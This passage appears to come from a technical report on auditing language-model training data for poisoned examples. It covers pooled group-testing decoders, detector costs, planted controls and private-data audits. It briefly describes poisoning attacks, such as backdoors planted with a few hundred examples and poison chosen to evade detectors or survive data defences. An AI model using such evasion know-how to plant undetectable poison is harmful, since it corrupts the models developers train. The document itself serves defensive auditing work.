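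For a pool t that contains item i, let P be the probability that all the other members are clean, judged without using the result of pool t itself. The pool's message to the item is a ratio R, which is the probability of the observed result if the item is defective, divided by its probability if the item is clean. With flip probability ρ,

R = (1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ − (1 − 2ρ)P) for a positive pool, and

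R = ρ / (ρ + (1 − 2ρ)P) for a negative one.

At ρ = 5%, this gives:

| Other members of the pool | R if positive | R if negative |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly all clean | 19 | 1/19 |
| Even chance of being all clean | 1.9 | 1/10 |
| Almost certainly include a defective item | 1 | 1 |

The item then adds up the evidence. Its log-odds of being defective are

λᵢ = ln(qᵢ / (1 − qᵢ)) + the sum of ln R over all its pools.

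The first term is the prior, which provenance raises or lowers. In the running dataset, it is −7.6 for every example under a uniform prior of 0.05%. With provenance, it is −4.7 for a risky example and −9.8 for a trusted one. A positive pool adds at most 2.9, so this gap of about 5.1 counts for almost as much as two of the strongest possible positive results. An example's prior also affects the other examples in its pools, because it changes P in each of those pools.

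To compute the item's message to each pool, the decoder takes the same sum without that pool's contribution and converts it into a probability. It uses these messages to calculate new values of P, and repeats the exchange for a fixed number of rounds. At the end, it flags every item whose log-odds exceed a threshold. A threshold of zero flags items that are more likely defective than not.

With 14 pools per example, each round takes 1.4 million messages in each direction, which an ordinary computer can handle easily. When all the priors are equal, counting positive pools, as in the modified COMP, is equivalent to stopping after the first round.

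In Aldridge and colleagues' simulations with 500 items, ten of them defective, and 5% of test results wrong, belief propagation needed the fewest tests, closely followed by linear programming. Noisy versions of DD and COMP needed considerably more. When the decoders were given the exact number of defective items, linear programming did best for most numbers of tests. The two best methods also have the least theory behind them, so an auditor has to rely on simulations to predict their error rates.

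### Why loops make the answer approximate

Belief propagation gives exact probabilities if no chain of messages can return to its starting point. Overlapping pools usually create such loops. In the six-item example, A and B are both in pools 1 and 3, so a message can travel from A to pool 3, to B, to pool 1, and back to A.

The effect is easy to calculate for a perfect test, with priors of 5% for A and 0.05% for B. Once pools 2 and 4 have cleared the other items, pool 1 shows that A or B is poisoned, which raises the probability that A is poisoned to 99%. Pool 3 shows the same thing, so it should not change the probabilities. Belief propagation treats this result as independent evidence and converges to 99.9995% for A and 0.05% for B, when the correct figure for B is 1%. The ranking is right, but an auditor who trusted these probabilities would consider B no more suspicious than before the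 tests.

Loops are unavoidable in a large plan. If there are 1,000 random pools and each example is in 14 of them, each example shares at least two pools with about 1,500 others. Most of these loops matter less than the one between A and B, because each pool contains many other examples and the two pools provide partly different evidence.

Gibbs sampling avoids the double counting. The decoder keeps a complete list of supposedly defective items. It repeatedly picks an item and randomly includes it in the list or leaves it out, with probabilities given by Bayes' rule. Over many steps, the fraction of steps in which an item is on the list approaches the true probability that the item is defective, but it is hard to know how many steps are enough.

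### Contact records in the decoder

Karimi, Heidarzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Group Testing with Side Information*, measured how much records of who met whom improve belief propagation. They simulated 500 people, each with a 1% chance of being infected at the start. Each pair then met with probability 0.008, which gives about four contacts per person, and an infected person infected each healthy contact with probability 0.1. On average, about seven people were infected by the time of the tests.

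The researchers compared three decoders. The first ignored the contacts and gave everyone a prior of 1%. The second adjusted each person's prior to the number of contacts, d, using the formula

1 − (1 − p)(1 − pc)^d,

where p is the initial infection rate and c the contagion probability. This gives 1.4% for a person with four contacts and 2% for a person with ten. The third decoder put the whole contact graph into the message passing, so that evidence about one person also changed the estimates for that person's contacts.

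With 350 random pools, the third decoder identified all the infected people, and nobody else, more often than the other two. The table shows its advantage in success probability. (Karimi and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative gains.)

| Compared with | 1% of results wrong | 5% of results wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted priors | 4% | 7.4% |
| No contact data | 24% | 43.5% |

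Most of the gain came from adjusting the priors, which requires no change to the decoder. This is encouraging for an auditor, who can turn provenance into priors without modelling every link between examples. But it is puzzling that such small adjustments helped so much. One possible reason is that the researchers used different pool sizes. Their design depends on the expected number of infections, and they give the figure of seven only for the two decoders that use contacts.

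The conditions also favoured the decoders with contact data. Karimi and colleagues gave these decoders the true contacts, infection rate and contagion probability, and gave all three decoders the test's error rate. For each number of tests, they chose the flagging threshold with the highest success rate, which an auditor can't do without knowing the answers. The error rates for individual people oscillated from round to round, so the researchers reported averages over many rounds.

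Using 350 tests for 500 people reduces the number of tests by only 30%, but individual testing would be less accurate. If 5% of results were wrong, it would misclassify about 25 people. The theoretical minimum at that error rate is about 75 tests.

The graph itself is less useful for training data, where the community model is the closer equivalent.

### Approximate message passing

A related family of decoders already uses the community model. *Contact Tracing Enhances the Efficiency of COVID-19 Group Testing* (Goenka, Cao and colleagues, 2020) adds contact-tracing data to two decoders for fixed pools. One is the lasso, which Lin and colleagues used on training runs, modified to use overlapping groups of people. The other is generalized approximate message passing, which Cao, Goenka and colleagues develop further in *Group Testing with Side Information via Generalized Approximate Message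 Passing* (2022).

This method doesn't send a separate message between every item and every pool. It keeps one running estimate for each and updates them as follows:

1. For each pool, add up the members' current probabilities to get the expected number of infected people, along with a margin of error. Compare this with the pool's result and calculate a correction.
2. For each person, combine the corrections from all their pools into a noisy reading vᵢ. The method treats this reading as the true status (0 or 1) plus random noise that follows a bell curve.
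3. Convert the readings into new probabilities using the side information, and repeat.

The side information enters only in the third step, so an auditor can change the model of the poison without rewriting the rest. In the family version, the probability that person i is infected is

P(family infected | readings of the whole family) × P(i infected | vᵢ, family infected).

If sources replace families, a few suspicious readings from one source would raise the estimates for all its examples. Cao and colleagues write the first factor using a sum over every pattern of infection in a family, and a source of 500 examples has 2^500 such patterns. But given that a family is infected, its members' infections are independent, so the sum equals a product with one term per member, which is easy to compute.

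In a second version, contact durations and distances determine each person's prior. Cao and colleagues simulated 1,000 people at four infection levels, with three numbers of tests. Using family and contact data, their decoders gave better trade-offs between missed infections and false alarms than noisy versions of COMP and DD. These were weak baselines, since neither uses side information and both did poorly against ordinary belief propagation in simulations by Aldridge and colleagues. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the family and contact data.

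They also found, more usefully for planning, that using the side information to design the pools added little once the decoder used it. This supports using the provenance records only in decoding.

In step 1, the method treats the number of infected people in a pool as roughly normally distributed. This approximation fits rare poison poorly, because a pool of 1,400 examples from the running dataset usually contains one poisoned example or none. The theory showing that approximate message passing is optimal also covers only certain random matrices, which don't include the ones in these simulations. An auditor would have to test the decoder on simulated audits with equally rare poison before relying on it.

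### Repeated misses of the same item

The decoders for noisy tests described here assume that errors in different pools are independent. In the noise models that Aldridge and colleagues define, the chance of a positive result depends only on how many items and how many defective items the pool contains, so all defective items are equally easy to detect. Even the models for dilution and for defective items that fail to register, which Chan and colleagues call activation noise, treat errors as independent from pool to pool.

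A detector that reads text is likely to behave differently. It may miss a subtly poisoned example in most or all of the pools that contain it.

Suppose the detector catches a typical poisoned example 95% of the time but a subtle one only 40% of the time, and gives false alarms for 5% of clean pools. In the plan with 2,000 pools, about 14 of the subtle example's 28 pools contain no other poison, and around six of those 14 will test positive. In 14 such pools, a clean example would have about one positive result and a typical poisoned example about 13. Six is far too many for a clean example, so a reviewer would be suspicious.

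Belief propagation with ρ = 5% allows only two explanations. Either the example is clean and six results are false alarms, or it is poisoned and the detector missed it eight times. The first requires fewer errors and has a higher prior probability. Even if the decoder has classified every other example correctly, it puts the probability that this one is poisoned at about one in 720,000. With twice as many pools, and 12 positive results out of 28, that probability falls to about one in 260 million, so additional testing only strengthens the wrong conclusion.

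The auditor can correct this by having the decoder consider a third explanation, that the example is poisoned but subtle. Suppose the decoder assumes that one in five poisoned examples is subtle, with a detection rate of 40%. The same six positive results then give the example a 40% probability of being poisoned, which is enough to justify reading it. With twice as many pools, the probability rises above 99.9%. This doesn't help with an example that the detector never catches.

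The auditor can also use the planted examples that measure dilution to check whether the detector tends to miss the same ones. Suppose the auditor puts 20 of them into ten otherwise clean pools each, and the detector catches them 80% of the time on average. If misses are independent, the detector is unlikely to miss any of the 20 more than five times. If it misses some more often than that, the auditor can give the decoder the observed range of detection rates, but this range may not hold for kinds of poison the auditor didn't plant.

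Repeated false alarms do less harm. A harmless example that triggers the detector in every pool containing it looks like poison, so the decoder flags it, and a person can read it and clear it. But it makes those pools useless for judging other examples. If the running dataset contained 50 such examples as well as the 50 poisoned ones, about three quarters of the pools would test positive instead of half, and the decoder would have to find 100 defective items using a plan made for 50.

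## What a pooled audit costs and what it can certify

In group testing theory, the cost of a plan is its number of tests, but an auditor pays for tokens when a language model reads the pools, for labor when people read them, and for computing time when each test means training a model. A plan with few tests can still be expensive if each test covers a lot of text.

### Fixed costs and costs per item

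Suppose that testing a pool of m items costs

S + L·m,

where S is a fixed part that every test incurs and L is the cost of adding one item. If every item is in r pools, the cost per item is

r·(S/m + L),

compared with S + L for checking each item alone. Pooling spreads S over m items but multiplies L by r, so it can save only on the fixed part. When people do the reading, the fixed part is close to zero, and putting every example in three pools simply triples the work.

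If the detector needs 2,000 tokens of instructions and the average example in the running dataset has 300 tokens, checking examples one at a time takes 2,300 tokens per example. Putting each example in three overlapping pools of 25 takes 3 × (2,000/25 + 300) = 1,140 tokens per example, about half as many. Most of the tokens in the single checks go to repeating the same instructions 100,000 times.

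Prompt caching is another way to avoid that cost. The provider stores the work a model has done on the opening of a prompt and charges less when a later prompt opens with the same text. Xie and Alanwar point out that this removes much of the financial reason for batching. If cached tokens cost a fraction c of the normal price, a single check costs cS + L. At c = 0.1, single checks fall to 500 tokens per example and the three pools to 924, so pooling costs almost twice as much. Single checks also prevent neighbouring items from affecting a verdict.

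A tenth of the normal rate is a realistic price for cached reads. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of December 2026, lists them at 0.1 times the normal rate on most models, 0.05 on Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.025 on Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI charges 0.1 times the normal rate on most of its recent models and 0.05 on its GPT-6.2 models. Providers cache the opening of a prompt only if it reaches a minimum length, which is 1,024 tokens on recent OpenAI models and 512 on Claude Haiku 5.5, according to AWS's *Prompt caching for faster model inference*. Instructions of 2,000 tokens meet both minimums if they come before the examples.

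The table compares four plans at Haiku 5.5's price of $0.10 per million input tokens. It leaves out the cost of the model's answers and assumes the test makes no errors.

| Plan | Tokens per example, no caching | Tokens per example, cached instructions | Cost for the dataset, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example at a time | 2,300 | 500 | $5 |
| Three pools of 25 per example | 1,140 | 924 | $9 |
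| Dorfman's two rounds, pools of 25 | 409 | 314 | $3 |
| 1,000 random pools of 1,400 | 4,220 | 4,202 | $210 |

The last plan has by far the fewest tests but is by far the most expensive, because the model reads every example 14 times. (Haiku 5.5 also costs five times as much for prompts over 100,000 tokens, assuming it accepts prompts as long as these.) Dorfman's scheme is the cheapest because the model reads nearly every example only once. Caching therefore makes pooling uneconomical only for fixed plans that need several readings of each example, which an auditor without a second round has to use.

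### When the comparison tips back

Three pools of 25 are cheaper than single checks only if the fixed part costs more than about 680 tokens at the normal price. Cached instructions of 2,000 tokens cost the same as 200 tokens at that price, so single checks are cheaper. The cached instructions would have to exceed about 6,800 tokens for the pools to be cheaper again, which is possible if they include a long policy and many worked examples.

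Caching can also fail, because OpenAI keeps stored work on individual machines and heavy traffic can send a request to a machine that doesn't have it. Storing the instructions again then costs 1.25 times the normal price. If this happened to more than about a fifth of requests under either plan, the three pools would be cheaper.

The detector's answer is another fixed cost of each test, and caching doesn't reduce it. On Anthropic's current models, output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, so 200 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would cost as much as 1,000 input tokens. Single checks would then cost the equivalent of 1,500 input tokens per example, and the three pools 1,044. This assumes that the detector writes no more reasoning for a pool of 25 examples than for a single example. If it writes 200 tokens for each example in a pool, the pools cost more than twice as much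 as single checks.

### Where the fixed part stays large

Testing a trained model takes a fixed amount of compute that caching cannot eliminate. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), a method for finding poisoned tasks in fine-tuned models, takes about 0.21 GPU-hours on an H100 NVL to audit each additional model. Auditing 1,000 models, one per pool, would take about 210 GPU-hours on top of training, while auditing 100,000 models trained on one example each would take about 21,000. Testing each example separately would also fail because a model rarely learns anything from a single poisoned example.

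*FedGT*, a federated learning project, had to work with secure aggregation, which lets the server see only combined results. Single checks are impossible in that setting, so they aren't an alternative to pooled checks.

When someone must review each query an auditor requests, how much pooling saves depends on what counts as a query. If one approved program can examine all the data, it can check each example separately and report the total. A fixed plan is then useful because it needs one approval, whereas an adaptive search with twelve rounds could need twelve. Pooling itself helps only if the data owner limits the number of tests or refuses to release results about single examples.

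### A cheap filter with escalation

A common alternative to pooling is to run a test that takes very little compute on every item and pass only the suspicious ones to a better test. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Deep Ignorance* to remove text about dual-use biology from pretraining data. They wanted a model that would lack this knowledge even after someone tried to restore it by fine-tuning.

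The filter has two stages:

1. A program looks for 6,178 technical terms in every document. It keeps documents with fewer than two of them and passes on the rest, which were 8.4% of about 410 million pretraining documents.
2. A small language model, ModernBERT-Large, scores those documents. O’Brien and colleagues had fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents. It reads long documents in chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores too high, which is the OR rule again.

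Building the filter and running both stages on all the data used 0.83% as much computation as the training run. About half of that was for generating synthetic documents to train the second stage, and less than a third was for scoring the escalated documents. The researchers left the keyword search out of the total because it ran on ordinary processors and needed little computation.

The keyword stage caught 98% of the target documents in the evaluation data. Its precision was 58% on scientific papers and 44% when the evaluation also included web documents. More than a third of the documents in that second set were targets, so precision would be far lower where targets are rare.

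To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. One used the keyword filter alone for the main training data and both stages for the final, higher-quality data. It scored 34% on a multiple-choice test of the unwanted knowledge, compared with 43% for an unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. Its average on general benchmarks was slightly higher than the unfiltered model's. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, but they could still use the knowledge when it appeared in the prompt.

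If a first stage passed 8.4% of the running dataset to the second stage, the second stage would make about 8,400 single checks. With cached instructions, these checks would use 42 tokens per example in the dataset, less than a twentieth of what the three pools use. No pooled test uses nearly so few tokens, so an auditor who has a good filter that takes little compute should use it.

A filter for poison is hard to find. O'Brien and colleagues knew the subject they wanted to remove and had thousands of papers from which to extract keywords. They didn't test their filter on poisoned data, and an auditor looking for unknown poison has no such keywords. General signs of trouble can be useless. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested a filter that removes the examples a model has most difficulty predicting. Of the 10,000 training examples, 1% taught the model to refuse certain requests. Removing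 half of the data removed 48% of the poison, about as much as random deletion would. The proposed explanation is that the model had already learned to refuse, so these examples were not hard to predict.

### Random sampling

An auditor can also read only a random sample. If 50 of the 100,000 examples are poisoned, a sample of about 5,800 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. A person who spends ten minutes on each example would need about 970 hours to read the sample. A model that reads the examples one at a time with cached instructions would use 2.9 million tokens, which cost about 29 cents at Haiku's price.

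Sampling can show that a dataset is poisoned, but it doesn't find every poisoned example. The sample would contain about three of the 50 poisoned examples on average, so the auditor would still have to find the other 47. Knowing that the dataset is poisoned may be enough for a developer who would then reject it. Sampling also requires less reading when the auditor cares only about larger attacks. An auditor needs to read only about 1,200 examples for a 95% chance of encountering at least one of 250 poisoned ones, the number that sufficed for a simple backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

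Very small samples usually miss rare poison. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent access to a fine-tuning dataset and to the model before and after training. The agent chose what to investigate and rated the risk. Across eight attacks, its best setup detected 56.2% of the malicious cases while wrongly flagging 1% of the benign ones. With access to the dataset alone, the detection rate fell to 23.1%. Attacks that mixed 1% harmful data into benign examples were hard to find this way because a few examples rarely showed anything wrong. An agent that reads 20 random examples has an 82% chance of missing poison at that rate, and a 99% chance at the rate in the running dataset.

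An audit of this kind is still useful alongside pooling. It can detect an attack by querying the trained model, and it requires one investigation instead of thousands of tests, though it doesn't identify all the examples responsible.

### From errors on pools to errors on examples

The cost of a test matters only in relation to what the audit finds. Suppose a pool of 25 examples tests positive 90% of the time if it contains one poisoned example and 2% of the time if it contains none. Each example is in three random pools, and the auditor has to decide how many of the three must test positive before flagging it.

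If all three must be positive, the audit finds 0.9³ = 73% of the poisoned examples. If two are enough, it finds

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97%.

A clean example can be flagged because of false alarms or because it shares pools with poison. Each of its pools has about a 1.2% chance of containing a poisoned example, so each tests positive with probability

0.012 × 0.9 + 0.988 × 0.02 ≈ 3.05%.

The chance that at least two of three do so is about 0.27%, which gives about 270 clean examples. The last column shows how long a person would take to read every flagged example, at ten minutes each.

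| Positive pools required | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples flagged | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 73% | about 3 | 7 hours |
| 2 of 3 | 97% | about 270 | 54 hours |
| 1 of 3 | 99.9% | about 8,900 | 1,490 hours |

The two-of-three rule seems best here. Its 54 hours of reading would cost far more than the $9 of tokens, so an auditor who pays people to check the results should worry more about false alarms than about token prices. The rule has about a 24% chance of finding all 50 poisoned examples, and it misses 1.4 of them on average.

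All these figures assume that errors in different pools are independent. If the detector misses the same tenth of the poisoned examples every time, every rule in the table finds 90% of them.

Checking examples individually is still a strong alternative to pooling. If a pool's 2% false-alarm rate arises because any of its 25 clean examples can trigger the detector, the rate for one example is about 0.08%. Checking every example once would then flag about 80 clean examples and find at least 90% of the poisoned ones, using 500 tokens per example instead of the 924 used by pooling. Pooling would find three or four more poisoned examples if errors are independent, and possibly none if they aren't.

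### Planting known examples

The 90% and 2% in this calculation are invented, and an auditor has to measure the real rates on the actual audit. The planted examples used to measure dilution and interference can also be used for this if the auditor puts them through the whole procedure. The measured rates then reflect the combined effect of every part of it, including the detector, the pool size and the flagging rule.

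Planting too many examples in the real pools would make more pools positive, so the audit would flag more clean examples. With 100 planted examples alongside the 50 real ones, the number of clean examples flagged would rise from 270 to about 760. Extra control pools, each with one planted example and 24 randomly chosen others, are safer. Testing 100 planted examples in three pools each takes 300 extra pools, compared with 12,000 in the audit itself. Whoever runs the tests shouldn't be able to tell which pools are controls. Pools of examples that people have already read and cleared can measure false alarms in the same way.

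A small number of planted examples gives only a rough estimate of the audit's detection rate. If the audit finds all 29 of 29 planted examples, the auditor can be 95% confident that it finds at least 90% of examples like them. If it finds 97 of 100, the true rate could be from about 91% to 99%. The planted examples should cover several kinds of poison, and the auditor should report results for each kind separately, because a good average can hide a kind that the detector never catches.

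The larger problem is that an attacker's examples may be harder to find than the auditor's. Auditors tend to plant copies of published attacks, which the detector's makers may also have used. An attacker can test candidates against a similar detector and keep the ones it misses. If the detector catches 90% of candidates, the attacker needs about 500 to get 50 that pass. The auditor would measure 90% sensitivity on random candidates, but the detector would catch almost none of the ones the attacker kept.

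Some poisoned examples may contain nothing a reader could recognise. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *Phantom Transfer* that one attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked. They recommend auditing the trained model as well. However, their main datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the percentage of poison. The result therefore shows that detectors can miss poison, but it is little evidence of whether 50 such examples in 100,000 would do any harm.

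### Auditing data that outsiders can't see

An outside auditor may never see the dataset at all. EleutherAI, an AI research group, worked with OpenMined, which develops software for private data analysis, to show how an outsider can still question it. They used OpenMined's library PySyft in the following way:

1. The evaluator receives mock data with the same structure as the private data but none of its contents.
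2. The evaluator writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The data owner reviews the program and either approves it or asks for changes.
4. The approved program runs on the private data, where it stays.
5. The owner inspects the results and decides what to release.

In the demonstration, EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents, and the evaluator searched them for mentions of three fairly harmless biological agents. The program scored each document by how characteristic the search terms were of it. It flagged about 60 documents, and the evaluator received only a summary.

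| Search term | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 79% | 79% |
| RSV | 11% | 60% |
| influenza | 21% | 57% |

The accuracy is unimpressive, but the project was about access. The method allows any Python program the owner approves, so a program could draw the pools, run the detector and return the results for decoding. The company wouldn't have to reveal any example's text until the auditor asked to confirm a suspected example.

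EleutherAI found it crucial for evaluators to assess their method before running it, because measuring performance on hidden data is hard. The auditor can use planted examples for this, either by adding them to the mock data or by including control pools in the program. But the mock data may be easier than the real data. The owner will also see the control pools when reviewing the code, so the auditor can't use them to secretly check the owner's honesty.

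The project left open how an evaluator can verify that the program ran as agreed and on the promised data. A cryptographic fingerprint published when the dataset was frozen would help, but only if the auditor can trust the machine that compares it with the data. Otherwise, a company could run the audit on a cleaned copy and report the result as if it came from the original dataset.

### What a clean result allows an auditor to say

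If people read every example the audit flags and find none poisoned, how much poisoning they can rule out depends on the test's sensitivity. The figures in the table are for the two-of-three rule. They hold if the audit misses each poisoned example independently of the others and readers recognise any poison it flags.

| Chance that a pool with one poisoned example tests positive | Poisoned examples found | Number ruled out with 95% confidence |
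|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 1 or more |
| 50% | 50% | 5 or more |
| 20% | 10% | 28 or more |
| 5% | 0.7% | about 410 or more |

A clean audit is much stronger evidence than a clean random sample of 5,800 if the detector is good, but weaker if the detector is poor, even though the audit covers every example. The random sample rules out only 50 or more poisoned examples. Assuming that the detector's misses are independent is also optimistic, because if all 50 poisoned examples follow one template that it can't recognise, it will miss them all.

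An auditor can therefore state, for example, that the audit tested all 100,000 examples in the frozen dataset and found no poison, and that the same procedure found 97 of 100 planted examples of the listed kinds. The auditor can add that the dataset is unlikely to contain poisoned examples that are as easy to detect as the planted ones. The result doesn't show that the dataset is free of poison or that a model trained on it is safe. It no longer applies once someone adds or changes data.

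A clean result also leaves some doubt about poison the detector can't recognise. Suppose that, before the audit, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that the dataset is poisoned, and that a fifth of plausible attacks are invisible to the detector. Even if the audit would certainly catch every other attack, a clean result lowers the 10% only to

0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) ≈ 2.2%.

A different kind of detector, or an audit of the trained model, could lower it further.

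Mathematical guarantees exist for a narrower problem. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an attack with a trigger works, it must change the data in a way that a statistical test can detect. The theorem covers data with a finite set of labels, from a source that was clean at some earlier point, and assumes that the order of the clean examples carries no information. In tests on images, the method's error rates were close to those of the best existing defences. The guarantee doesn't extend to the running dataset, which has free-text answers instead of labels and no earlier version known to be clean.
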